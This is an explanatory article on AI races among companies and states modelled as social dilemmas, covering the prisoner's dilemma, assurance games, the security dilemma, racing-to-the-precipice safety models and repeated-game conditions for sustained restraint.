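# Corporate and Military AI Races as Repeated Social Dilemmas

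## What makes a race a social dilemma

An AI race is a competition in which companies, armed forces or states each try to develop or use more capable AI sooner than their rivals. While a developer tests a system, secures it or learns how it works, a rival may pull ahead. Researchers who study such races take most of their tools from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and from the older study of arms races between states. Much of their work is about whether the competitors are stuck in a race that none of them wants, or whether some of them want it.

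The heads of the leading companies say they would like to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked developers to adopt pacing, deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without halting it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*), and so did Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Anthropic had already made a similar call in early June, and Altman in late July. Yet by Amodei's own account AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the industry after working at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two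 companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

People who say they prefer a slower race may keep racing for several reasons. Racing may be the better choice for each of them whatever the others do. Each may be glad to slow down but doubt that the others will. Or some may like the race more than they admit, since it is easy to call for restraint in public. Each of these explanations can be stated precisely in game theory.

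### Four games from one table

A game has players, choices and payoffs. Here the players, A and B, could be two companies or two states. Each chooses between restraint, which means developing more slowly or more safely than it could, and racing, which means giving up safety or joint benefit for speed or relative advantage. A payoff is how good a player judges an outcome to be for itself. In the table below, 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 its worst, and A's payoff comes first.

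| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B shows restraint (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* writes the ordering as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for racing alone, R for mutual restraint, P for mutual racing and S for restraint alone.

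Swapping two neighbours in that ordering produces a different game each time.

| Game | Racing alone (T) | Both restrained (R) | Both racing (P) | Restrained alone (S) | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Both race |
| Assurance game | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Both show restraint, or both race |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | One races, the other holds back |
| Deadlock | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Both race |

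In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, both players like mutual restraint best, and each races only if it expects the other to. The political scientist Robert Jervis took the name "stag hunt" from Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag together unless one runs off after a rabbit. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) stressed how easily suspicion undermines cooperation. A hunter who voices doubt about the others gives them a reason to doubt him, and running off then becomes sensible. In chicken, mutual racing is the worst outcome, so each player wants to race but would rather give way than have both race. In deadlock, both players prefer racing to mutual restraint. An observer who sees two parties racing cannot tell from their behaviour alone whether they are in deadlock, a prisoner's dilemma, or an assurance game in which trust has broken down.

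Those three games differ in where a player ranks mutual restraint. It ranks above racing alone in an assurance game, between racing alone and mutual racing in a prisoner's dilemma, and below mutual racing in deadlock. Planners sometimes fail to consider mutual restraint at all. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built, and favoured building. He never considered that neither might build, although he conceded that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off than before. That concession rules out deadlock, at least for Britain. Britain was in a prisoner's dilemma if being the only one to build was worth the expense, and in an assurance game if it was not, but the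 memorandum does not settle which.

### From two players to many

*Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) gives the standard definition of a social dilemma for groups of any size. Each individual gets a higher payoff for the selfish choice no matter what the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if all choose selfishly. Of the four games above, only the prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions. Chicken and the assurance game fail the first, and deadlock fails the second. Some writers use the term more loosely, for any conflict between individual and joint interest, and many disagreements about whether AI races are social dilemmas start from this difference in definition.

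Dawes's definition compares each player's outcomes only with that player's other possible outcomes, so nobody has to weigh an American gain against a Chinese loss. He illustrated it with herdsmen on a common pasture that feeds ten bulls of 1,000 pounds each. Adding an eleventh bull reduces the weight of every bull to 900 pounds. A herdsman who goes from one bull to two gains 800 pounds of cattle, but the total for all the herdsmen falls by 100 pounds, to 9,900. Every other herdsman has the same reason to add a bull.

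Dawes also distinguished payoffs from utilities, which include everything that moves a person to choose, such as conscience, social norms and concern for others. Two chief executives may face a dilemma in market share and revenue but not in what they want overall, if both care enough about avoiding a catastrophe. This is one reason people who agree about the commercial facts can still disagree about which game the executives are playing.

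When a race has more than two players, each player's outcome also depends on how many of the others show restraint. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Every player has the same two choices, does best by making the selfish one, and gains from each other player's restraint. Schelling defines k as the size of the smallest group whose members benefit from showing restraint together, even if everyone else makes the selfish choice.

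Suppose that six companies race, and let *m* be the number of other companies showing restraint. A company that races gets 2*m*, and a company that shows restraint gets 2*m* − 3, so racing is always better by 3. If all six race, each gets 0, and if all six hold back, each gets 7. If only two hold back, they get −1 each, which is worse than if all six race. If three hold back, they get 1 each, so *k*, the smallest number of companies that gain by holding back together, is 3. The three that keep racing get 6 each, which causes resentment among the three that hold back.

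The same numbers illustrate two less obvious results of Schelling's. First, a restrained group can be too large for the remaining companies to gain by joining it. Once three companies have committed to restraint, the other three would still gain by joining together, since they would get 7 each instead of 6. But if four have committed, the remaining two get 8 each by racing and would drop to 7 by joining, so they have no reason to agree to join. Second, grouping the companies can change the game. If the six form two blocs of three, and each bloc decides as one, then each bloc does better by holding back whatever the other does (7 against 6 if the other holds back, 1 against 0 if it races), so there is no longer a dilemma. Schelling showed that under other payoffs, two equal blocs may face an assurance game, a game like chicken where each wants to do the opposite of the other, or a prisoner's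 dilemma again. So one cannot infer the game between two countries from the game among the companies inside them.

The size of k depends on what restraint achieves. Schelling contrasted a lighthouse with a whale hunt. A few shipowners can share the cost of a lighthouse and still profit, however many others use it for free. Whalers who limit their catch gain nothing if enough outsiders hunt without limit. Safety research that everyone can use resembles the lighthouse. Slowing the most dangerous capabilities is more like the whale hunt, since a single developer who continues can undo the effect of the others' restraint, and the reward for continuing may grow as more rivals stop. Schelling also warned that he was mostly treating an easy case, in which players can see what the others choose. Enforcement depends on whether outsiders can observe each player's conduct or only the total.

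### The security dilemma

States can also enter a race even if none of them wants an advantage. John Herz called this the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Where groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry about attack. Each therefore gathers power to protect itself, which makes its neighbours feel less secure. They prepare for the worst, and their preparations confirm the original fear.

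The security dilemma is a mechanism, rather than a payoff ordering, that can drive states with assurance-game preferences into mutual racing. The more harm a state would suffer if caught unprepared, the worse the dilemma gets. Jervis pointed out that a state can wait to see what its rival does if it would survive being cheated, but not if one surprise could destroy it. Even a state that trusts its rival's current government has to consider what the next one might do, because leaders cannot bind their successors.

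Jervis argued that the security dilemma is more severe when attack has the advantage over defence and when states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The first condition covers both the cost of offsetting an opponent's spending and the benefit of striking first. If 50 cents of defence cancels a dollar of offence, a rival's extra $100 million calls for a reply of $50 million, the reply to that is smaller still, and the buildup settles down. If offence is cheaper, each reply has to exceed the last. When weapons can be told apart, a state reveals something about its intentions by buying only those, such as fortifications and fixed guns, that protect its territory without threatening anyone else's.

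Jervis called the situation doubly dangerous when attack has the advantage and states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Peaceful states then buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike early. He thought Europe before 1914 came close to this. If defence has the advantage but the weapons still look alike, the dilemma is milder, and states with modest demands can often all be secure at once. Jervis believed most of history had been like this. If attack has the advantage but the weapons are distinguishable, peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning, though aggression remains possible. If defence has the advantage and the weapons are distinguishable, a state content with what it has gains nothing by buying offensive arms.

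Decision makers' beliefs matter as much here as the technology. Jervis argues that the European powers of 1914 could have protected themselves with trenches and machine guns if they had understood the weapons they already had. AI doesn't fit neatly into his scheme, because the same model can find a software flaw for a defender or an attacker, and a data centre's size and location don't show which use its owner intends.

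### Three contests under one name

The phrase "AI race" runs together at least three contests, with different players and different things at stake.

Companies compete for customers, investment and technical capability. The main competitors in late 2026 are the frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the highest current capability: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot also compete. Such competition is not a social dilemma by default. Dawes compared the overgrazed pasture with Adam Smith's butcher and baker, whose self-interest feeds their customers, and observed that the two cases differ in whether selfish conduct harms or helps other people. Faster AI development helps others when it brings cheaper and better products but harms them when it skips safety work, and the same product launch can do both.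 Escaping the companies' dilemma is also not always good for the public. Schelling noted that conspirators organising a monopoly are also solving a many-party prisoner's dilemma, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination among AI companies would be legally challenging without government support.

Armed forces compete to use AI in weapons, targeting, intelligence and planning. Here restraint means testing systems thoroughly before using them, or keeping people in charge of decisions to use force. The United States and China have the largest programmes, and Russia, Ukraine and Israel have all used AI in war. Jervis's two conditions apply most directly to this contest.

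States also compete for general superiority in AI as a source of wealth and power. The main competitors are the United States and China. In an essay covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei ranked China second to the United States in AI capabilities. Asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, President Donald Trump said that the United States was ahead and should stay there, "because whoever wins AI wins". Taken at face value, his answer describes a situation closer to deadlock than to a social dilemma, at least on the American side.

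The contests affect one another. A law that slows every American company equally could end a dilemma among those companies, but US officials could still see it as slowing the United States while China continues. Amodei raises the same worry when he writes that not building the technology may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

### Why the kind of game matters

Schelling drew the distinction that matters most for policy, between better outcomes that last on their own once everyone confidently expects them and those that need coercion, an enforceable contract or some way to make each party's choice depend on everyone else's.

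In an assurance game, mutual restraint holds by itself once the players have good reason to believe each other. The useful tools are therefore communication and verification, which lets each party check that the other is keeping its promise. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, such reassurance doesn't help, because a player certain that its rival will hold back still does better by racing. Somebody has to change the payoffs. Dawes called this the simplest remedy but acknowledged that rewards and policing use up resources, sometimes more than the cooperation is worth. They also require someone able to impose them. A government can impose them on companies in its own territory, but no authority can do the same to the United States and China. Repeated play can partly substitute for such an authority, since a party that expects to meet its rival again has reason to fear retaliation.

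Amodei's proposals include both kinds of remedy. Outside evaluators working inside each company address mistrust, and Anthropic has promised to accept them whatever its rivals do. Common limits on the rate of progress, backed by governments, address the temptation to race while others hold back. In chicken, the players need to settle who gives way, and inspectors cannot settle that for them. In deadlock, neither inspection nor a promise of mutual restraint helps, because the players prefer the race to a joint slowdown. They would have a reason to negotiate only if their goals changed or they came to expect more harm from the race.

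## One-shot models of the trade-off between safety and speed

Writing down the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma is easier than explaining why an AI race should have them. One-shot models derive the payoffs from things people disagree about, such as how likely a rushed system is to cause a disaster, how much the winner gains and how bad it is to lose. Each competitor decides once and cannot respond to the others' choices.

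### Racing to the Precipice

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. After that, only the winner's safety level matters. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone.

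A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's advantage over the second team. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the second team gets (1 − *e*)*s*. To win instead, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and winning at that level is worth about *s* − Δ to it. So overtaking doesn't pay as long as

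*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The leader gets 0.4 and the second team gets 0.2. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win, and they would get 1 and 0.5. But the second team could then win by dropping its safety level to just under 0.8, which is worth more to it than 0.5, so the teams would not both stay at full safety. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2. If instead the lead grows to 0.5 and enmity stays at 0.5, the leader can take full precautions.

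The overall risk is the average risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. When everybody's capability is public and μ is no larger than *e*, it is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)). Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. The table applies their formulas to two settings, the second of which has larger differences in capability relative to what a team can gain by skimping on safety.

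| What teams know | Two teams (*e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | Five teams (*e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | Two teams (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | Five teams (*e* = 1, μ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 78% | 86% | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk in every row. When capabilities are public, a leader with more rivals is more likely to have one close behind. But extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and a weak team rarely beats four others.

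Armstrong and colleagues describe a "curse of too much information" because the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But the first setting in the table shows that once teams know their own capability, learning their rivals' can make the race safer.

Enmity is the easiest of these quantities to change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every company to donate part of any enormous profits. If the companies in the worked example pledge half the prize to causes they mostly like, with an enmity of only 0.2 towards the donation, losing becomes less bad compared with winning, and effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. The leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.72, and both companies are better off even after the donation, with payoffs of about 0.65 and 0.47. The pledge is difficult to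 enforce, however, because a company that wins on this scale may be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it.

### When it helps to know where a rival stands

In the Armstrong model the highest score wins for certain, however small the margin. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore let the weaker side sometimes win. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

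exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where *m* is how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at *m* = 1 and an 88% chance at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the Armstrong model returns.

Public knowledge of capabilities then has two opposite effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, and states that discover they are level cut safety drastically. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is very decisive. With enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness, *m*, is above about 6. Below that, cutting safety improves the chance of winning too little, so evenly matched states stop doing it. Secrecy is more dangerous in these less decisive races because a state that believes itself weak may gamble.

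Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the American missile buildup after 1957. Soviet leaders boasted about their missile production without proving it, the US Air Force concluded that it was far behind, and the United States rushed. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. They illustrate the danger of openness with Sputnik, whose public launch showed that the two countries were closely matched and set off the space race. One case for each danger illustrates the mechanism but hardly tests it, and they concede that the space race was probably less risky than many others.

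They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution, and both become less careful.

A close race is sometimes safer than a lopsided one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to control its risks. When the rivals are bitter enemies and the state that is behind is fairly capable, that state deploys despite the risk, and the danger falls if it catches up. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, it waits, and catching up raises the danger. In the same model, making the riskiest technology somewhat safer can tempt states to deploy it when they otherwise wouldn't have. Publishing either capabilities or safety findings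 may therefore help or hurt, depending on how hostile the rivals are and how far apart they are in capability.

### RAND's model: the same race, two different games

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask more directly which game two countries are playing. Their report for RAND, an American research organisation, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for people in most economic and military thinking. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. The model has four parameters:

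- *A* is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first.
- *B* is the payoff to the other country.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still comes first against one that accelerates. It is below one half.
- *c* is the cost to each country if either of them accelerates. It stands for misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that accelerates alone improves its chance from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The better chance adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to its expected payoff, but accelerating subtracts *c*. If the gain exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller than *c*, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the payoffs of an assurance game.

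Let *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, so that accelerating alone is worth 2 before costs.

| | Both at baseline | Accelerating alone | Both accelerate | At baseline alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *c* = 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Assurance game |

In both rows, a country whose rival accelerates does better by accelerating too. This follows from the assumption that one reckless country is enough to cause the whole cost, so the other's caution doesn't reduce it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might create more risk than one. If the second country's acceleration added a further cost of 3 in the first row, each country would get 2 when both accelerated. That is less than the 3 a country gets by holding back while its rival accelerates, so the game would become chicken.

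The model also excludes deadlock, because a positive *c* means that both countries always prefer a shared baseline pace to shared acceleration. It therefore cannot help determine whether some government actually prefers shared acceleration.

### Caring about relative position

The same facts can produce a different game if a state cares about being ahead. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe a geopolitical rival whose utility is its own capability minus ψ times the other side's. At ψ = 0 it cares only about its own capability, while at ψ = 1 a unit gained by the other side lowers its utility as much as a unit of its own raises it. They find that preferences for relative capability push safety down to a floor.

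The reason is that safety often benefits both sides, and a country that cares about its relative position gives less weight to benefits it shares with its rival. Suppose a precaution costs a country 2 units of capability but saves each country 5 units by preventing an accident. The country's net gain is 3 − 5ψ, which is 3 at ψ = 0. Above ψ = 0.6 the gain is negative, so the country drops the precaution, although the accident would hurt it too.

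Under the same weighting, a little rivalry is enough to change RAND's assurance game. Mutual restraint is worth 6 − 6ψ and accelerating alone is worth 5 − ψ, so each country is again tempted to accelerate once ψ exceeds 0.2. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma until ψ reaches 1, where neither country gains anything from mutual restraint. Above 1, the game is a deadlock. Rivalry could therefore keep two governments from agreeing on a slowdown even if they agreed on every estimate of the danger.

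### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

The argument that it is not uses a short calculation. Suppose that two states can each either build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, or hold back. If neither builds, each gets 0. If at least one builds, there is a chance *p* that people lose control of the system, and then both states lose *D*. Otherwise the winner gains *W* and the other state loses *L*. If both build, each is equally likely to win.

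If its rival holds back, a state gains by building only if (1 − *p*)*W* exceeds *pD*. The temptation to race alone disappears once *p* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. If its rival builds, a state does better by building too, because the rival has already exposed both to the danger. The states are therefore in an assurance game when *p* is above the threshold. When *p* is below it, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, or in deadlock if winning is good enough compared with losing that both prefer a race to no race.

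The cost of losing, *L*, doesn't appear in the threshold, although fear of losing to China is a common argument for racing. *L* does affect how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. With *W* = 1, *D* = 9 and *p* = 20%, the state must be more than 44% confident if losing costs it 1, and more than 80% confident if losing costs it 9, as much as a catastrophe. Someone who expects defeat to bring permanent totalitarian rule can therefore accept that the race is an assurance game and still refuse to be the first to hold back.

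*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the premises of people who favour racing. It assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational actors that understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that a technology this powerful also makes a race extremely dangerous, because racing raises the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the system and of undermining liberal democracy. States therefore face a trust dilemma, their name for an assurance game.

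The threat to democracy is the weakest of those three reasons for governments to hold back. Citizens would suffer from a concentration of power, but the officials who acquired it might not mind. The argument about trust also depends on verification. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, because the project would be separate from the rest of the economy. That description fits a secret government programme better than today's race, in which companies develop their most capable models to sell to ordinary customers.

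*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests when a moratorium would serve each state's own interest. A state either pauses, which makes its system completely safe, or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*, where *W* is the winner's advantage over the loser, from 0 to 1. The model also includes the leading state's head start and technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the outcome less predictable.

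With *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and no head start, their formulas imply that both states race if *C* is below about 1.6 and are in an assurance game if it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races. This cannot happen in RAND's model. It can here because a state that pauses may still win, and its win is then safe, so its own caution lowers the risk.

A head start can make things worse by ruling out a mutual pause. When *C* = 2.5, meaning a catastrophe is two and a half times as bad as a safe win is good, evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause. With a head start of 0.1, the state behind races whatever the leader does, and the leader races in response. With a head start of 0.2, the leader is far enough ahead to pause anyway while the other state keeps racing. The 0.1 case resembles that of the capable but hostile laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

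These figures depend on the 15% estimate, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are closer to 5%, and at that level evenly matched states need a *C* of about 2.9 rather than 1.6 before a mutual pause can hold. The assumption that a pause removes all the risk is also generous. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. But most of this evidence is about experts and the public, while the model depends on what the leaders of the competing states believe.

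Calling the race a prisoner's dilemma assumes that the leaders involved think catastrophe is unlikely, or value winning so much that they would take the risk even if their rival held back. Calling it an assurance game assumes that they fear catastrophe enough to hold back if their rival does. Both assumptions are compatible with a large harm from losing.

Some people argue that a careful state has an additional reason to race if it expects its rival's system to be less safe than its own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses a plan of this kind by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which the United States builds a lead and then negotiates an international safety regime from a position of strength. The plan assumes that the United States would still consider such a regime important once it was ahead. It also requires a large lead, since a small one leaves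 no room for safety in the Armstrong model.

### What a single decision leaves out

One-shot models are good at showing which belief a conclusion depends on, but the belief itself has to come from outside the model. There are no established values for *C*, *e* or ψ, and the models mostly assume that both sides agree on them. A leader's incentives can also differ from the country's. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidential elections, held every four years, may reward a short-term lead over long-term safety.

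The models can represent cheating only crudely. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assigns a value of 1 to an agreement that both sides keep and 0 to a catastrophe, and includes the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins the race that follows. Suppose winning is worth 2, losing is worth 0, and the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Breaking the agreement is then worth 0.9 to a state with a 50% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, and 1.26 to a state with a 70% chance. Quick detection keeps the chance of winning close to 50%, so keeping the agreement is the better choice.

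Detection matters mainly because the other side can respond, which cannot happen in a one-shot model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that react to one another over time. It finds that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can keep new capabilities internal for longer, because a company that abandons pacing can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

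## Models of repeated races with many competitors

Real competitors choose repeatedly, and each can see at least part of what the others did before. In such a repeated game, a competitor that races now can therefore lead the others to race in later rounds. The resulting loss may outweigh the gain from racing now, even if every round is a prisoner's dilemma.

### How retaliation sustains restraint

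Suppose two companies use permanent retaliation, which game theorists call the grim trigger. Each shows restraint until the other races once, and then races forever. Each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. The discount factor δ, which is between 0 and 1, reflects impatience and the chance that there will be no next round.

With T, R and P again standing for racing alone, mutual restraint and mutual racing, a company that always shows restraint gets R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A company that races gets T once and P in every later round. Restraint is the better choice if

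R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2), the threshold for δ is 0.5. At δ = 0.8, lasting restraint is worth 15 and racing is worth 12. At δ = 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and racing about 5.3. Even a patient company can fall below the threshold. A company that values next year's profit at 95% of this year's but sees only a 50% chance that the contest will last another year has a δ of 0.475.

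Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy in which a company starts with restraint and then copies its rival's previous move. A rival that has raced can restore mutual restraint by holding back for one round while the other company retaliates. Tit-for-tat must therefore also deter a single round of racing, which requires δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), where S is the payoff to a company that holds back while its rival races. With S = 1, this threshold is also 0.5.

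Mutual restraint is one of many patterns that retaliation can sustain. The folk theorem states that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. For example, one company could race every third round while the other always held back, with average payoffs of 3.33 and 2.33. Permanent mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, however patient the players are, so the theorem doesn't predict that restraint will last.

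Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose each company chooses at the start between permanent retaliation and always racing, with δ = 0.8. Two retaliators get 15 each and two racers get 10 each. If a racer meets a retaliator, the racer gets 12 and the retaliator 9. Each company then does best by matching the other, so trust and verification matter again.

The threat of losing a rival's future restraint can deter racing only if nobody knows which round will be the last. In a known final round there is no future restraint to lose, so both competitors race. Because both expect this whatever they do earlier, nothing deters them from racing in the round before, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round.

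### More competitors

A public-goods game extends the calculation to *N* companies. In each round, every company has one unit, which it can keep (racing) or give up for the common benefit (restraint). Each unit given up produces *r* units of benefit, shared equally among all *N* companies, including those that gave up nothing. When *r* is between 1 and *N*, a company that gives up its unit gets back only *r*/*N* of it, so racing is always better in a single round.

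If everyone shows restraint, each company gets *r*. If everyone races, each gets 1. A company that races alone gets 1 + *r*(*N* − 1)/*N*. Putting these payoffs into the two-player formula gives the condition for permanent retaliation to work:

δ ≥ (*N* − *r*)/(*r*(*N* − 1)).

| Companies (*r* = 1.5) | All restrained | Racing alone | All race | Lowest δ that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
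| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.35 | 1 | 0.63 |

The threshold stays below 1/*r*, or 0.67 here, however many companies join. It rises only because more companies divide the same benefit. If each unit given up were instead worth 0.75 to every company, as in the two-company row, no matter how many there are, the threshold would fall from 0.33 with two companies to 0.08 with five, because a company that races would risk losing the restraint of more rivals. Market revenue is like the first case because companies have to divide it, while a lower chance of catastrophe is closer to the second because one company's safety doesn't use up another's. The effect of group size also varies in experiments with one-shot games. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2015) found that larger groups cooperated more in a public-goods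 game but less in a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

The formula assumes that everyone punishes a single defector, which is harder in a group than in a pair. In the public-goods game, companies can punish only by racing themselves, which also hurts those that kept their promise. If one of five companies races, the other four still get 1.2 each if they keep holding back, but only 1 each if they all retaliate. They therefore have a reason to tolerate the defector, which gets 2.2 a round, and a company that foresees this may not be deterred. The four can keep holding back if their δ is at least 0.78. If a second company defects, the remaining three get only 0.9 each and do better by racing.

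Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1988 that reciprocity rarely evolves in large groups, even if the members meet repeatedly. They studied players who cooperate as long as enough of the others cooperated in the previous round. Tolerant players keep cooperating alongside free riders, and the free riders do better. Strict players stop cooperating after the first defection, but while they are rare, they are hardly ever in a group where cooperation lasts. If one player in ten is strict, a random partner is strict 10% of the time, but four random partners are all strict only 0.01% of the time.

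Later work mostly supports this pessimism. *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem* contrasts tit-for-tat's success in two-person experiments with many disappointing results in larger groups, and *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* finds that the success of reciprocal strategies depends critically on group size. Reciprocity may be fragile even without large groups. In the simulations of *Super-additive cooperation*, reciprocal strategies spread and persist if strategies can differ in only two respects. If strategies can differ in three or four, reciprocal ones often spread but never last. More hopefully, *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* describes a simple rule that supports cooperation in larger groups even when players make mistakes. Players following this rule cooperate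 only after a round in which everybody made the same choice.

In these evolutionary models, successful strategies spread by imitation or inheritance, and players can't negotiate. The heads of a few AI companies, however, know who their rivals are and can agree on terms before anyone moves. Boyd and Richerson's result is therefore stronger evidence against restraint arising by itself than against negotiated restraint.

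### What weakens repetition in an AI race

The thresholds above assume that the contest goes on whatever happens, that everyone sees every move correctly, and that the players and the stakes stay the same. An AI race may violate all of these assumptions.

A decisive win is the most serious problem, because a defeated rival cannot retaliate. For the two companies with δ = 0.8, restraint is worth 15 and racing 12. Suppose that a company that races while the other holds back has a 20% chance of a win that ends the contest, and that both companies race from then on if the attempt fails. If the win is worth *V*, racing is worth 10.4 + 0.2*V*, which is more than restraint once *V* is above 23. With a 50% chance of success, *V* only has to be above 14, so even a prize worth less than lasting restraint can break the agreement.

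Racing in secret delays retaliation. If rivals need *L* rounds to notice, a company that races collects T for *L* rounds instead of one, and δ^*L*, rather than δ, must reach the threshold for cooperation. With two companies and a threshold of 0.5, δ must be at least 0.71 if detection takes two rounds and 0.84 if it takes four. Arms-control treaties often include inspections for this reason.

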